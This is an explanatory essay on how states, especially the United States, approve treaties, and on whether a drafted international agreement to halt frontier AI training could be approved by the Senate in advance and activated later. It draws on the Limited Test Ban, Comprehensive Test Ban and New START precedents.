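# How states approve treaties, and whether an AI halt agreement could be approved in advance

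## What has to be approved, by whom and when

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. It binds only the states that have accepted it, and each state's constitution determines who can accept it. This may be the president or cabinet alone, the whole legislature, one chamber, or some mixture of these. Acceptance can take days or decades. For most subjects the delay is tolerable, since an agreement on extradition or double taxation will be about as useful next year as it is now.

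An AI halt agreement would bind the states that join it to stop or cap the training of the most capable AI systems. Training is the computation, spread over thousands of specialized chips, that produces a new AI model or improves an existing one. No group of states has concluded such an agreement, but some members of the US Congress have taken up the idea. In September 2026, seventeen Democratic senators urged President Trump to seek an AI safety pact with China and consider a mutual pause (IANS, *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*, 2026). In the same week, lawmakers unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

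### The MIRI draft agreement

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI far more capable than people, have drafted a possible halt agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It has fifteen articles with commentary. The researchers offer the text as an illustration and describe its numbers as guesses.

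The main limits are set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that make up a training run. The draft forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP, or a trillion trillion operations, and any further training of a finished model above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and those ceilings need prior approval and monitoring throughout. Smaller runs need no permission. These ceilings are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft estimates that about 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and lists higher ceilings, of 10^25 and 10^27, in others.

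The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of a technical body that runs the system day to day. Other states would join later and would get a seat on the Council only if its members gave them one.

Most of the domestic burden would fall on private companies. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, a government would have to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. Large data centers could stay in place under private ownership, with inspectors inside, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips. Operators would have to switch off their chips if it could not be established through monitoring what the chips were doing. A company planning a training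 run above 10^22 FLOP would have to report it in advance, open its training code and data to review, and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site before starting.

The government would also have to ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and assign an agency to enforce the ban. It would have to protect whistleblowers, and to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council ordering an inspection. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the MIRI draft requires owners to consolidate chips in monitored facilities, but seven include on-site inspectors. Almost any halt agreement would therefore need someone's permission to let foreign officials into private buildings.

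A legislature voting on this draft would also be voting on a procedure for changing it. The head of the technical body could change the FLOP limits immediately for thirty days if inaction posed a security risk, and the change would last longer if the Council agreed. Amendments to the articles would take effect on the Council's consensus, without further ratification. The technical reason for this flexibility is that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. After two years, a run at the same limit would therefore achieve what had previously required roughly nine times as much computation. But a senator who votes for a limit of 10^24 FLOP would in effect also be voting for whatever limit the United States and China later agree on.

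Delay matters for a halt because the activity it would stop can happen faster than a legislature can act. Scher and colleagues calculate that a data center with the power of 100,000 H100s would reach the 10^24 limit in about three hours. Chips also keep accumulating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an illustrative model of a US-China pause and finds that two years of growth in computing power cut the time a lagging country needs to catch a leader that has paused from 12 months to under six. That leaves the leader less time to respond if the other country cheats.

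### From negotiation to activation

People use "approved" for several different stages in making a treaty. Negotiation ends when governments settle the wording. Signature authenticates the text and signals an intention to join. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules on treaties, a state that has signed subject to ratification must not defeat the agreement's object and purpose in the meantime. This duty is much weaker than a duty to carry out the agreement.

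Legislative approval is domestic permission for the executive to go ahead, and by itself it gives other governments no commitment to rely on. That commitment comes from consent to be bound, the formal international act by which a state accepts the agreement. This act is often ratification. In the United States, the President ratifies treaties after the Senate consents, although newspapers write that the Senate ratifies them. A President can leave a treaty unratified even after the Senate has consented. For simpler agreements, signature alone can be the consent to be bound, and any domestic permission then has to come before signing.

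Entry into force is when the agreement starts to bind the states that have consented to it, usually once an agreed number of states, or certain named ones, have done so. Implementing legislation is the domestic law that makes the agreement's duties enforceable against companies and people. These steps can be years apart. According to Scher and colleagues, the START treaty on US and Soviet nuclear weapons was signed in 1991 after nine years of intermittent negotiation, and entered into force only in 1994.

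A standby text is an agreement that governments negotiate in full before they need it. Its obligations apply only when some act or event activates them. Ordinary treaties do not have this activation step.

| Step, in rough order | Who acts in the United States | Can it be finished before a crisis? |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The President's negotiators | Yes |
| Signature | The President or a delegate | Yes |
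| Legislative approval | The Senate, both houses, or nobody, depending on the route | Yes, if lawmakers will vote on a text that nobody needs yet |
| Implementing legislation | Both houses and the President | Yes, with duties that begin only at activation |
| Consent to be bound | The President | Yes, unless the President holds it back to serve as the activating act |
| Entry into force | Nobody separately; it follows from the agreement's own conditions | Yes, if the main duties lie dormant until activation |
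| Activation | Whoever the text or a statute names | No |

As a matter of law, six of the seven steps can come early. The MIRI draft does not yet provide for this. It counts several deadlines from entry into force, but it has no article on signature, ratification or how entry into force comes about, and no separate activation step. A government that wanted a standby text would have to add all of these. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, does favor building the technical, legal and institutional means for a halt (an "Off Switch") first and using them later.

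Activation would also start a separate, slower schedule for monitoring clusters, set out in an appendix to the draft. Authorities would monitor clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth and those above 100 by the hundredth. The smallest covered clusters would take until the second year, which is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in the article itself. The appendix also assumes that states will have been tracking the larger clusters before the agreement enters into force, and a government might need legal authority for that too.

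### Three American routes

An earlier version of MIRI's text, published as If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a central international agency, a council of fifteen states and the word "treaty" in its title. Its drafters admitted to being "not well-versed in international law". The later version dropped the word in favor of "agreement", and in international law the change makes no difference. The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as an international agreement concluded between states in writing and governed by international law, whatever its title. (The United States signed the Convention in 1970 and the Senate has never consented to it, though American officials accept much of it as custom.)

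In US law, "treaty" usually refers more narrowly to an agreement made through the process in Article II of the Constitution. An Article II treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present before the President may ratify it. If all 100 senators are present, 67 must vote in favor, so 34 opponents can block it. The House of Representatives does not vote on consent.

Every other agreement that binds the country internationally is called an executive agreement, a term that covers very different kinds. A congressional-executive agreement is approved by statute, with a majority in both houses. In the Senate, an ordinary bill often needs more than a majority, because it generally takes 60 votes to end debate. A sole executive agreement needs no vote, since the President makes it on presidential constitutional authority alone, and it cannot exceed that authority. Other executive agreements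 rest on an earlier treaty, which in practice means that the Senate consented to them indirectly when it consented to the treaty. A nonbinding instrument, such as a joint statement of intent, also needs no vote and creates no legal obligation.

The United States has long made most of its international agreements as executive agreements rather than Article II treaties. In the first fifty years under the Constitution, the federal government made 60 Article II treaties and 27 executive agreements, according to part of a draft restatement of US foreign relations law prepared for the American Law Institute's 2026 meeting and posted on its ALI Adviser site. Between 1939 and 1989, it made 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements. Presidents made very few of the modern agreements on their own authority alone. Of the international agreements reached between 1946 and 1972, 88.3 percent rested at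 least partly on a statute and 5.5 percent solely on executive authority.

These figures do not show which route a halt agreement could take. Any such count includes many agreements on mail and customs procedures, which are hardly comparable to a pact that lets Chinese inspectors into American data centers. According to The ALI Adviser, it is unclear and contested which agreements must go to the Senate, and Presidents and Congress have mostly settled the question between themselves, case by case, without the courts. If enough senators thought a President had chosen the wrong route, the President would face a constitutional dispute in addition to the one about AI.

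### Approval before and after negotiation

Congress can approve an agreement before it is negotiated. In 1792 it authorized the Postmaster General to make arrangements with foreign postmasters for the delivery of mail, and later that year the United States concluded one with Britain for Canada, apparently the first congressional-executive agreement. Congress did not have to vote on the finished agreement because it had already approved it in the statute. Congress can also wait and vote on a finished text. Lawmakers then know what they are approving, but the other government has to make concessions without knowing whether Congress will accept the result.

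With a standby text, lawmakers could vote on the full wording after the negotiation but before the crisis. If that vote lets the executive bind the state later without another vote, it is a pre-authorization. The term also covers looser statutes, in which the legislature approves a purpose and some limits and leaves the wording to the negotiators. The looser the statute, the more a later court or Congress can dispute whether it covers a particular agreement.

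### When an agreement becomes law at home

Consent to be bound would make the United States answerable to China, but American courts might not be able to enforce the agreement against American companies. According to ASIL's *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, treaty provisions have effect as law in US courts only if they are self-executing, meaning that courts can apply them directly without further legislation, or if an act such as a federal statute has implemented them. Many agreements are not self-executing, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015).

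In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court accepted that the United States had an international obligation to comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice, but held that the obligation was not domestic law that bound the Texas courts. It also held that the President could not turn the obligation into domestic law by memorandum, because only Congress could do that.

Much of the MIRI draft could not plausibly be self-executing. Article IX requires each party to enact or amend statutes as necessary to penalize forbidden research, and American lawyers generally agree that a treaty cannot create a federal crime or appropriate money without an act of Congress. The question of money would soon arise, since Scher and colleagues suggest that the government might centralize chips by using its power to take private property, which the Constitution allows only with compensation.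 They also cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for controlling private industry under a treaty, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998, 18 months after the United States ratified the convention in April 1997. So even a President with the support of 67 senators would probably need the House as well before the halt could work inside the country.

Congress can also pass a later statute that overrides the domestic effect of a treaty or congressional-executive agreement. The country remains bound internationally, and is therefore in breach. Courts try to read the statute and the agreement as consistent.

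Other states also differ on whether a treaty can become domestic law without a statute. In monist states, such as the Netherlands, suitable treaty provisions become domestic law once the state has accepted and published them, and courts may apply them. In dualist states, such as Britain, a treaty doesn't change anyone's legal rights until Parliament passes a statute. The difference matters less for a halt agreement than it may seem, because the agreement's central duties fall on governments ("each Party prohibits and prevents") and don't specify offenses or penalties. A Dutch court would therefore have little to apply directly, and the Dutch government would probably need a statute too.

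### Provisional application

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets states apply a treaty, or part of one, provisionally before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states have otherwise agreed to it. The obligations are binding while provisional application lasts. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty, was applied provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s. Syria used provisional application in a crisis. When it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes, it undertook to apply the convention provisionally during the month before it entered into force for Syria.

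Provisional application could put a halt into effect between signature and ratification, but states can leave it easily. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, any of them can end its own provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. The MIRI draft, by contrast, requires twelve months' notice from a party that wants to withdraw. Article 25 also does not specify the source of a government's domestic authority to apply a treaty provisionally. An American President who promised to apply a halt agreement provisionally would need a basis for that promise in an existing statute or treaty or in the President's own constitutional powers, and would also need authority under domestic law to close a privately owned data center.

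## Senate consent after signature: New START and the test ban treaties

The legal scholar Hathaway writes in *The Death of Article II Treaties* that presidents have sent most arms control agreements to the Senate as Article II treaties, and that the Senate has sometimes insisted on this. A halt agreement would restrain a dangerous technology that two rivals possess, so many senators would probably regard it as arms control and expect to vote on it.

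### How a treaty moves through the Senate

The President first sends the Senate the signed text and supporting papers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the treaty then goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which can report it to the full Senate favorably, unfavorably or without a recommendation. The committee can also do nothing. It has no deadline, and its inaction doesn't send the treaty back to the President.

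Once the committee reports a treaty, it goes on the Executive Calendar, the list of treaties and nominations ready for the floor, and waits there for a day. The majority leader can then call it up with a motion that opponents can't debate, so they can't filibuster (prolong debate to prevent a vote) at this point. Senators first consider the treaty's text, which a simple majority can amend. Amending the text is a drastic step because the other country would have to accept the new wording. The Senate often skips this stage by unanimous consent and goes straight to the resolution of ratification, the document on which senators vote.

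Senators can attach conditions to this resolution, again by simple majority. The conditions state how the United States understands the treaty or what the President must do before or after ratifying it. Opponents can filibuster the resolution, as they can a bill, until 60 senators vote for cloture, which limits further debate to 30 hours. Consent then takes two-thirds of the senators present and voting. This is more votes than cloture needs, so a filibuster mostly just delays the treaty. If the resolution passes, the President may ratify the treaty by signing a formal instrument and exchanging it with the other state, or depositing it with whoever keeps the treaty's records.

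These rules impose almost no minimum time, because senators can waive the one-day waits by unanimous consent. A Senate in a hurry could approve a treaty within days. In 2022 it received the protocols admitting Finland and Sweden to NATO on July 11 and approved them by 95 votes to 1 on August 3, 23 days later, according to the Senate's record of *Treaties with Floor Status Actions in the Current Congress*. But those protocols added allies and did not require any American company to stop doing anything.

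Senate rules set no deadline for acting on a treaty. A committee chair who dislikes a treaty can leave it alone for years, and a majority leader may not want to give it a week of floor time. Most recent treaties have therefore passed by unanimous consent, and Hathaway points out that a single senator can then block one by objecting. The leader can get around the objection only by giving the treaty that floor time.

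A treaty stays pending when a two-year Congress ends, whereas a bill lapses. If the committee has reported the treaty but the Senate hasn't finished with it, the treaty returns to the committee, which has to report it again. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, was pending from 1976 until the Senate consented to it in 1990.

### The Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963

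The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it in Moscow on August 5, 1963. President Kennedy sent it to the Senate three days later, and the Foreign Relations Committee held about two weeks of hearings. The Senate consented 50 days after signature, on September 24, by 80 votes to 19. Kennedy ratified the treaty on October 7, and it entered into force on October 10.

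Much of this speed came from leaving underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. The three governments had been discussing a ban on all tests since 1958 but could not agree on how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow on its territory. Underground tests were the hardest to detect from abroad, so a treaty that left them out needed no inspectors. It also let American laboratories go on developing weapons by testing underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on the condition that the government adopt four safeguards, including an active program of underground tests, and Kennedy accepted them.

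Senators had also been involved before there was a treaty text. In May 1963, 34 of them sponsored a resolution calling for a ban of roughly this scope, and a group from both parties attended the signing in Moscow. Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, publicly supported the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had happened less than a year earlier, and parents were worried about radioactive fallout in milk.

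A halt modeled on the MIRI draft would have few of these advantages. It would stop the main activity instead of moving it somewhere less visible, and it would depend on inspectors, because satellites can detect a data center but not what its chips are computing. An AI agreement as easy to approve as the 1963 treaty could cover only what each side can check from outside, which may be too little to make it worth signing.

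### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 to 1999

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) forbids all nuclear explosions, including those underground. President Clinton was the first leader to sign it, on September 24, 1996, and he sent it to the Senate a year later. Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* describes what followed. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, said he would take up the treaty only after the committee had voted on two unrelated sets of agreements, which Clinton had not yet submitted. For almost two years nothing happened. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators asked Helms for hearings, and he refused. In September one of them, Byron Dorgan, threatened to hold up the Senate's business until the treaty reached the floor.

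Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, then surprised the Democrats by offering them a vote. He was confident he could defeat the treaty, and the alternative he offered was no vote until the next Congress. On October 1 the Senate agreed unanimously to bypass the committee, debate for 18 hours and vote within two weeks. By comparison, the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, had received 23 days of committee hearings and nine days on the floor.

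Within days the treaty's supporters knew they would lose and tried to call off the vote. Sixty-two senators said in a letter that they would prefer a delay. But changing the unanimous agreement to vote required unanimous consent, and a few conservatives, including Helms and Jon Kyl of Arizona, refused. The Democrats then tried to take the treaty off the Executive Calendar, which needed only a simple majority, and lost 55–45 after Lott withheld his approval. On October 13 the Senate rejected the CTBT, with 48 votes for, 51 against and one "present". This was 1,114 days after signature and 12 days after the agreement to vote.

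Clinton blamed the process, saying that opponents had refused hearings for two years and then demanded a decision in a week. Lott answered that senators had found the treaty unverifiable and "fundamentally flawed". The rush gave the administration no time to bargain, and the agreement allowed each party's leaders only one amendment to the resolution. But Lott already had enough votes to defeat the treaty when he made his offer. More time would probably have led to a postponement, and the treaty seems unlikely to have gained the 19 more votes it needed.

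The objections would also have been hard to meet with more hearings. The administration's witnesses conceded that small tests might go undetected but argued that such tests did not matter militarily. The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories said they could keep the arsenal reliable without testing if Congress fully funded the program of experiments meant to replace it. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, doubted that this would work and objected that the ban had no end date. Clinton had offered six safeguards, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs testified in favor of the treaty. Similar assurances had worked in 1963 for a ban that, unlike the 1999 treaty, left the laboratories free to test and had the Republican leader's support.

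A halt treaty would attract the same objections. Some senators would worry that China was hiding data centers, and others that a long pause might end the American lead. After the Senate rejected the CTBT, Clinton continued the testing moratorium in effect since 1992, which he could do because the government runs its own nuclear tests. But private companies train the leading AI models, so a President whose halt treaty had failed would need some other legal authority to make them stop.

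The Senate could still approve the treaty after rejecting it, and by 2011 the Obama administration was publicly arguing for it again. Writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring replied in *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* that nothing had changed in 12 years and that senators should honor the earlier decision.

### New START, 2010

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed it on April 8, 2010. The Senate received it on May 13, and the Foreign Relations Committee approved it by 14 votes to 4 on September 16. Republicans then gained six Senate seats in the midterm elections. On November 16 Kyl, who had led the campaign against the CTBT, said he did not think the Senate could finish work on New START before the new Congress convened. The Arms Control Association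 quoted a Senate staffer as saying that "the price for New START just went up". If the Senate had missed that deadline, the treaty would have gone back to the committee, and its supporters would have needed more Republican votes to approve it.

Much of what the administration conceded to win Senate consent was outside the treaty. Kyl got a commitment of $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear arsenal and the laboratories that maintain it, according to The Washington Times (2010). Republicans also persuaded Obama to write a letter supporting all four planned phases of missile defense for the United States and Europe.

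Senators obtained further concessions through the resolution of ratification. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Approves New START* reports that the committee's version required the President to certify, before the treaty entered into force, that the United States could monitor Russian compliance. Isaacs and Reif report that senators added two amendments on the floor, one by Kyl to speed up funding for the weapons complex and another rejecting Russia's interpretation of the treaty's language on missile defense. Because these provisions changed the American resolution and not the treaty's text, Obama did not have to reopen talks with Russia.

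The concessions mattered to at least some Republicans who voted yes. Senator Johnny Isakson of Georgia said the amendments had dealt with "the two contentious points", missile defense and modernization (Congressional Record, 2010). Another senator said the treaty might as well be called the "Missile Defense and Nuclear Modernization Act of 2010".

Kyodo News' *U.S. Senate ratifies new arms reduction pact with Russia* (2010) reported that the Senate voted 67–28 for cloture. The next day, December 22, the Senate consented by 71 votes to 26, 258 days after signature. Kyl got the $85 billion but still voted no, as did 25 other Republicans. But he told the Senate that this time he had not pressed his colleagues to do the same, and 13 Republicans voted yes.

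| Treaty | Signed | Senate vote | Days between | Result | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | August 5, 1963 | September 24, 1963 | 50 | Approved, 80–19 | 25 of 33 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | September 24, 1996 | October 13, 1999 | 1,114 | Rejected, 48–51 | 4 of 54 |
| New START | April 8, 2010 | December 22, 2010 | 258 | Approved, 71–26 | 13 of 42 |

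### Thirty-four votes

Under a two-thirds rule, a treaty needs two votes in favor for each vote against. In a full Senate, 34 votes can block a treaty, and slightly fewer are enough when senators are absent. Only 97 senators voted on New START, so it needed 65 votes and 33 opponents could have defeated it.

The Democratic caucus will have 56 members in the Senate that sits from January 2027, leaving 44 Republicans. Altimari and Lesniewski (2026), in *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*, reported the Democratic total after the last race of the November midterms, in which Democrats gained nine seats. The 56 include two senators who caucus with the party but don't belong to it (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*).

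If all 56 supported a halt treaty and every senator voted, the treaty would need four Republicans for cloture and 11 for consent, so 34 Republicans could defeat it. Eleven is a quarter of the 44 Republicans, a somewhat smaller share than voted for New START and a far larger share than voted for the CTBT.

Democratic presidents submitted all three of those treaties, but until January 2029 only a Republican President could submit a halt treaty. Republican senators might find it easier to support a treaty that Trump had negotiated. The Senate approved Nixon's ABM Treaty, which limited missile defenses, by 88 votes to 2 in 1972 and Reagan's INF Treaty by 93 to 5 in 1988. Democrats could then become the obstacle, since any 34 of their 56 senators could also block the treaty. They will also control the committee and the floor schedule, so a Republican President would have to submit the treaty and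 Democratic leaders would have to bring it to a vote. It is unclear how many Democrats would vote yes. The 17 who signed the September 2026 letter to Trump are about a quarter of the 67 votes required.

### Few treaties now reach a vote

Between 1930 and 1999 the Senate approved an average of just over 15 treaties a year, according to Hathaway. President George W. Bush submitted well over 100 in eight years, and the Senate approved most of them. Obama submitted 38, and the Senate approved 15 while he was in office. Trump had submitted one by the start of 2019. In *Treaties in the Age of Donald Trump*, Bromund (2019) saw little harm in this. He noted that Trump had approved six treaties in his first two years, only one fewer than Obama in his last two, and argued that the agreements Trump was ending were symbolic ones.

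The numbers have since fallen further. In August 2026, *Treaties*, a list on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's website, had only one entry for the Congress that began in January 2025, a treaty with the United Arab Emirates on legal assistance in criminal cases. It reached the Senate in the last days of Biden's presidency. The list had two entries for the previous Congress. According to *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (Hollis 2026), the State Department reported 311 other agreements and instruments to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025, of which 223 were binding.

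Part of the decline has little to do with the Senate, because the United States already has tax and extradition treaties with most of the countries it wants them with and needs fewer new ones. A halt agreement would also get far more attention from senators than a fisheries protocol does. Still, New START was the last treaty limiting American weapons that the Senate approved, and many senators in 2027 will never have voted on one.

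### The case for and against the two-thirds rule

Defenders of the rule say it produces commitments other governments can rely on. A treaty with 67 votes nearly always has support in both parties, so the next President has less reason to abandon it. Agreements made without the Senate have been less stable. Roll Call's *The Senate's treaty oversight has atrophied just as it's needed most* (2022) describes how Trump left both the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal, and how Biden rejoined the Paris agreement. While Biden was trying to revive the Iran deal, 49 of the 50 Republican senators all but promised that the next Republican President would leave it again. The defenders' argument is particularly strong for a halt, since China would be giving up its own AI development in exchange for an American promise that has to last for years.

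Senate consent doesn't make a treaty permanent, though. The Senate approved the ABM and INF treaties almost unanimously, but George W. Bush withdrew from the first in 2002 and Trump from the second in 2019, both without a Senate vote. Each treaty had lasted about thirty years, whereas Trump announced that he would leave the Paris Agreement, which the Senate never voted on, less than a year after it entered into force. The two-thirds vote may not explain the difference, because an agreement that both parties like would probably survive a change of President under any procedure.

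The rule also lets skeptical senators demand a better agreement. In the 1970s, many senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet explosions well enough to police the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, and they called for on-site monitoring. Negotiators eventually added it. According to Woolf's *Renegotiating Arms Control Agreements* (2015), most analysts think the new terms made compliance easier to verify, but negotiating them delayed the treaty by nearly 15 years. Both governments pledged to respect the treaty's limit in the meantime, so the delay did less damage than it might have.

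The main complaint against the two-thirds rule is that it lets a minority block a treaty. In principle, that minority could come from the 17 least populous states, which elect 34 senators and have about 7 percent of the population of all the states. Those senators are unlikely to vote together, since the states include both Vermont and Wyoming, but 34 senators from one party can also block a treaty.

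The CTBT is a poor example of the two-thirds rule blocking a treaty, because it failed to win even a simple majority. By Woolf's count, it is also the only one of about 20 arms control agreements signed in the 60 years to 2015 that the Senate voted down. The rule had more effect on treaties that came to a vote late or never did. Carter signed SALT II, which limited American and Soviet nuclear forces, in June 1979. Its supporters probably lacked the votes, and he withdrew it from consideration after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December.

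Supporters of the Chemical Weapons Convention put off a Senate vote in September 1996 because they weren't sure of two-thirds. The Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with nearly 30 conditions. Under a majority rule, New START could have passed on Democratic votes alone, perhaps soon after the committee approved it in September 2010. Getting the Republican votes needed for two-thirds took another 97 days and the promise of $85 billion. A halt agreement signed during a crisis might need approval sooner than that.

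## Senate consent given in advance or kept in reserve

The Senate could save those months by voting before a crisis begins. It could consent to a finished agreement, which the President would leave unratified until the country needed it. Or it could consent to an agreement not yet written, within limits it set. Presidents have often waited years after the Senate's consent to ratify a treaty, usually for routine reasons. Consent to an unwritten agreement is much less familiar, and senators and courts might not accept it.

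### Consent before negotiation

In the usual order, the President negotiates and signs a treaty, the Senate consents, and the President ratifies. The legal scholar Galbraith (2012) argues in *Prospective Advice and Consent* that the Constitution does not fix the order of the first two steps and that the Senate should sometimes consent first. Article II gives the President the power to "make Treaties" with the Senate's advice and consent, but it doesn't specify when the Senate must act or how complete the text must be by then. The clause on appointments does specify an order, in which the President first nominates an official and then, with the Senate's consent, appoints that person.

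In August 1789, George Washington went to the Senate in person to discuss a treaty with several Native American tribes before he opened negotiations. The Heritage Foundation's *Treaty Clause* suggests that the framers may have assumed treaty-making would work this way, whether or not they required it. According to the Senate's reference page on treaties, Washington became frustrated when the senators referred the matter to a committee. *The Negotiation Of Treaties*, a chapter from an older treatise, recounts that the next year he wrote to them instead, asking for advice on a new boundary treaty with the Cherokee.

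The Senate's answer in 1790 was close to an advance resolution. It consented to new terms with the Cherokee as long as the payments did not exceed $1,000 a year, and in July 1791 Washington's negotiator agreed to that sum. A similar promise about Algiers proved useless. In 1792, when Algiers was holding thirteen American sailors captive, the Senate agreed to approve a treaty that ransomed them for up to $40,000. By the time negotiators signed a treaty in September 1795, Algiers had captured about a hundred more Americans and the price was over $600,000.

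In June 1846, a month after war with Mexico began, President Polk sent the Senate a British proposal for dividing the Oregon territory and asked whether he should accept it. Two days later, more than two-thirds of the senators voting advised him to accept it. His secretary of state signed the treaty on June 15, and the Senate consented on June 18.

The Senate voted again on the finished text of the Cherokee, Algiers and Oregon treaties. These cases show that senators can commit themselves early, but they are weaker evidence that a President could ratify a treaty without going back to the Senate, as a halt agreement would require.

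Galbraith's practical case is mostly about efficiency. She argues that the present order limits how many treaties the country can make, slows down even minor ones and leaves some major multilateral treaties waiting indefinitely. In a later article, *Rejoining Treaties* (Galbraith, 2020), she notes that from 2001 through 2010 the Senate approved only one treaty over any recorded dissent, which must be New START.

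She also expects advance consent to give American negotiators more power, presumably because other governments would know that the President could ratify the agreement. But a public resolution would also reveal to China the minimum that the Senate would accept.

Galbraith has "broad-brush" consent in mind, so a resolution for a halt would describe an agreement without supplying its wording. The resolution would probably have to name China as a necessary party, give a range for the training limit, set a minimum standard for inspections and expire after a few years.

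By consenting in advance, senators would give up the vote at which they have the most leverage. Republicans obtained $85 billion for the nuclear arsenal after Obama had signed New START and needed their votes. Senators could ask for as much in return for an advance resolution, but they couldn't object to a clause that nobody had drafted yet.

A treaty ratified this way would also invite a lawsuit. A company that had to shut down a training run could argue that two-thirds of the Senate had never agreed to this particular treaty. Courts usually dismiss lawsuits over foreign policy because the people suing can't show that it harmed them personally, but the company could easily show this. A court might still side with the President, and Galbraith's reading of the text and history would support that ruling. But the halt would be in force before the courts settled the question, and China would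 have reason to wonder how long the American commitment would last.

### Consent held for later ratification

A Senate resolution consenting to a treaty normally has no expiry date, so the President can ratify the treaty at once, years later or never. Rademaker (2021), in *Are There Shortcuts for the U.S. to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty?*, gives the example of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which the Senate approved in 1965 and President Nixon ratified in 1972. Ratification of two other treaties was delayed because Congress had not yet passed the domestic laws they required.

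| Treaty | Senate consent | US ratification | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations | 1965 | 1972 | About 7 years |
| Genocide Convention | February 19, 1986 | November 25, 1988 | 2 years 9 months |
| 2005 amendment to the nuclear material convention | September 25, 2008 | July 31, 2015 | 6 years 10 months |

The Genocide Convention obliges its members to make genocide a crime. President Truman sent it to the Senate in 1949. The Senate consented in 1986, on the condition that the President not complete ratification until Congress had passed the necessary criminal law. President Reagan signed that law on November 4, 1988, and the United States ratified the convention three weeks later.

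The 2005 amendment requires states to protect nuclear material and facilities within their borders and to make sabotaging them a crime. The Senate consented to it in the last months of George W. Bush's presidency. Congress did not pass the criminal provisions until June 2015, in a law mainly about surveillance, and the Obama administration ratified the amendment eight weeks later.

Both the diplomatic convention and the nuclear amendment passed from a President of one party to a President of the other without the Senate voting again. This is encouraging for a standby text, which might also have to wait through several elections. Congress would need to pass the implementing legislation for a halt at about the same time as the Senate consented, or the President could have the Senate's permission but be unable to carry out the agreement.

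The Senate could also attach a condition like the one it placed on the Genocide Convention. It could consent to a halt agreement but forbid the President to ratify it until China had completed its own approval or the President had certified that a stated danger existed. Ratification would then activate the agreement.

This arrangement gives other governments little to rely on, because a President who has the Senate's consent is still free not to ratify. China might prefer that the United States immediately ratify an agreement whose main duties would not apply until triggered. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, which created NATO, works somewhat like this. Its promise of mutual defense bound the United States from the start, but the allies did not invoke it until after the attacks of September 11, 2001. However, the treaty lets each ally decide what help to give, whereas a halt would require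 specific and expensive acts within days.

A text can also become outdated while it waits. Suppose a halt agreement waited as long as the nuclear amendment did, while the computation needed for a given level of AI capability kept falling by a factor of three each year. By the end, a training run at the agreement's original limit would achieve what had required almost 2,000 times as much computation when the wait began. The President could not lower the limit alone before ratifying, because the Senate's consent covers only the text it approved.

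A standby text would therefore need a procedure for updating its limits that could be used before activation. The Senate has accepted a narrower procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets certain technical changes to the annexes take effect without ratification if no member objects. The MIRI draft would allow much bigger changes, including amendments to the articles. Some senators might see approving it as consent to a treaty that hasn't been written yet, even if they had the full text of the draft.

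### The President's power to leave

The Constitution has no rule about who can take the United States out of a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) describes how the practice changed. In the nineteenth century, Presidents and Congress usually treated the decision as a shared one. In 1899 President McKinley ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland without Congress's approval, and over the next century it became normal for Presidents to withdraw from treaties this way.

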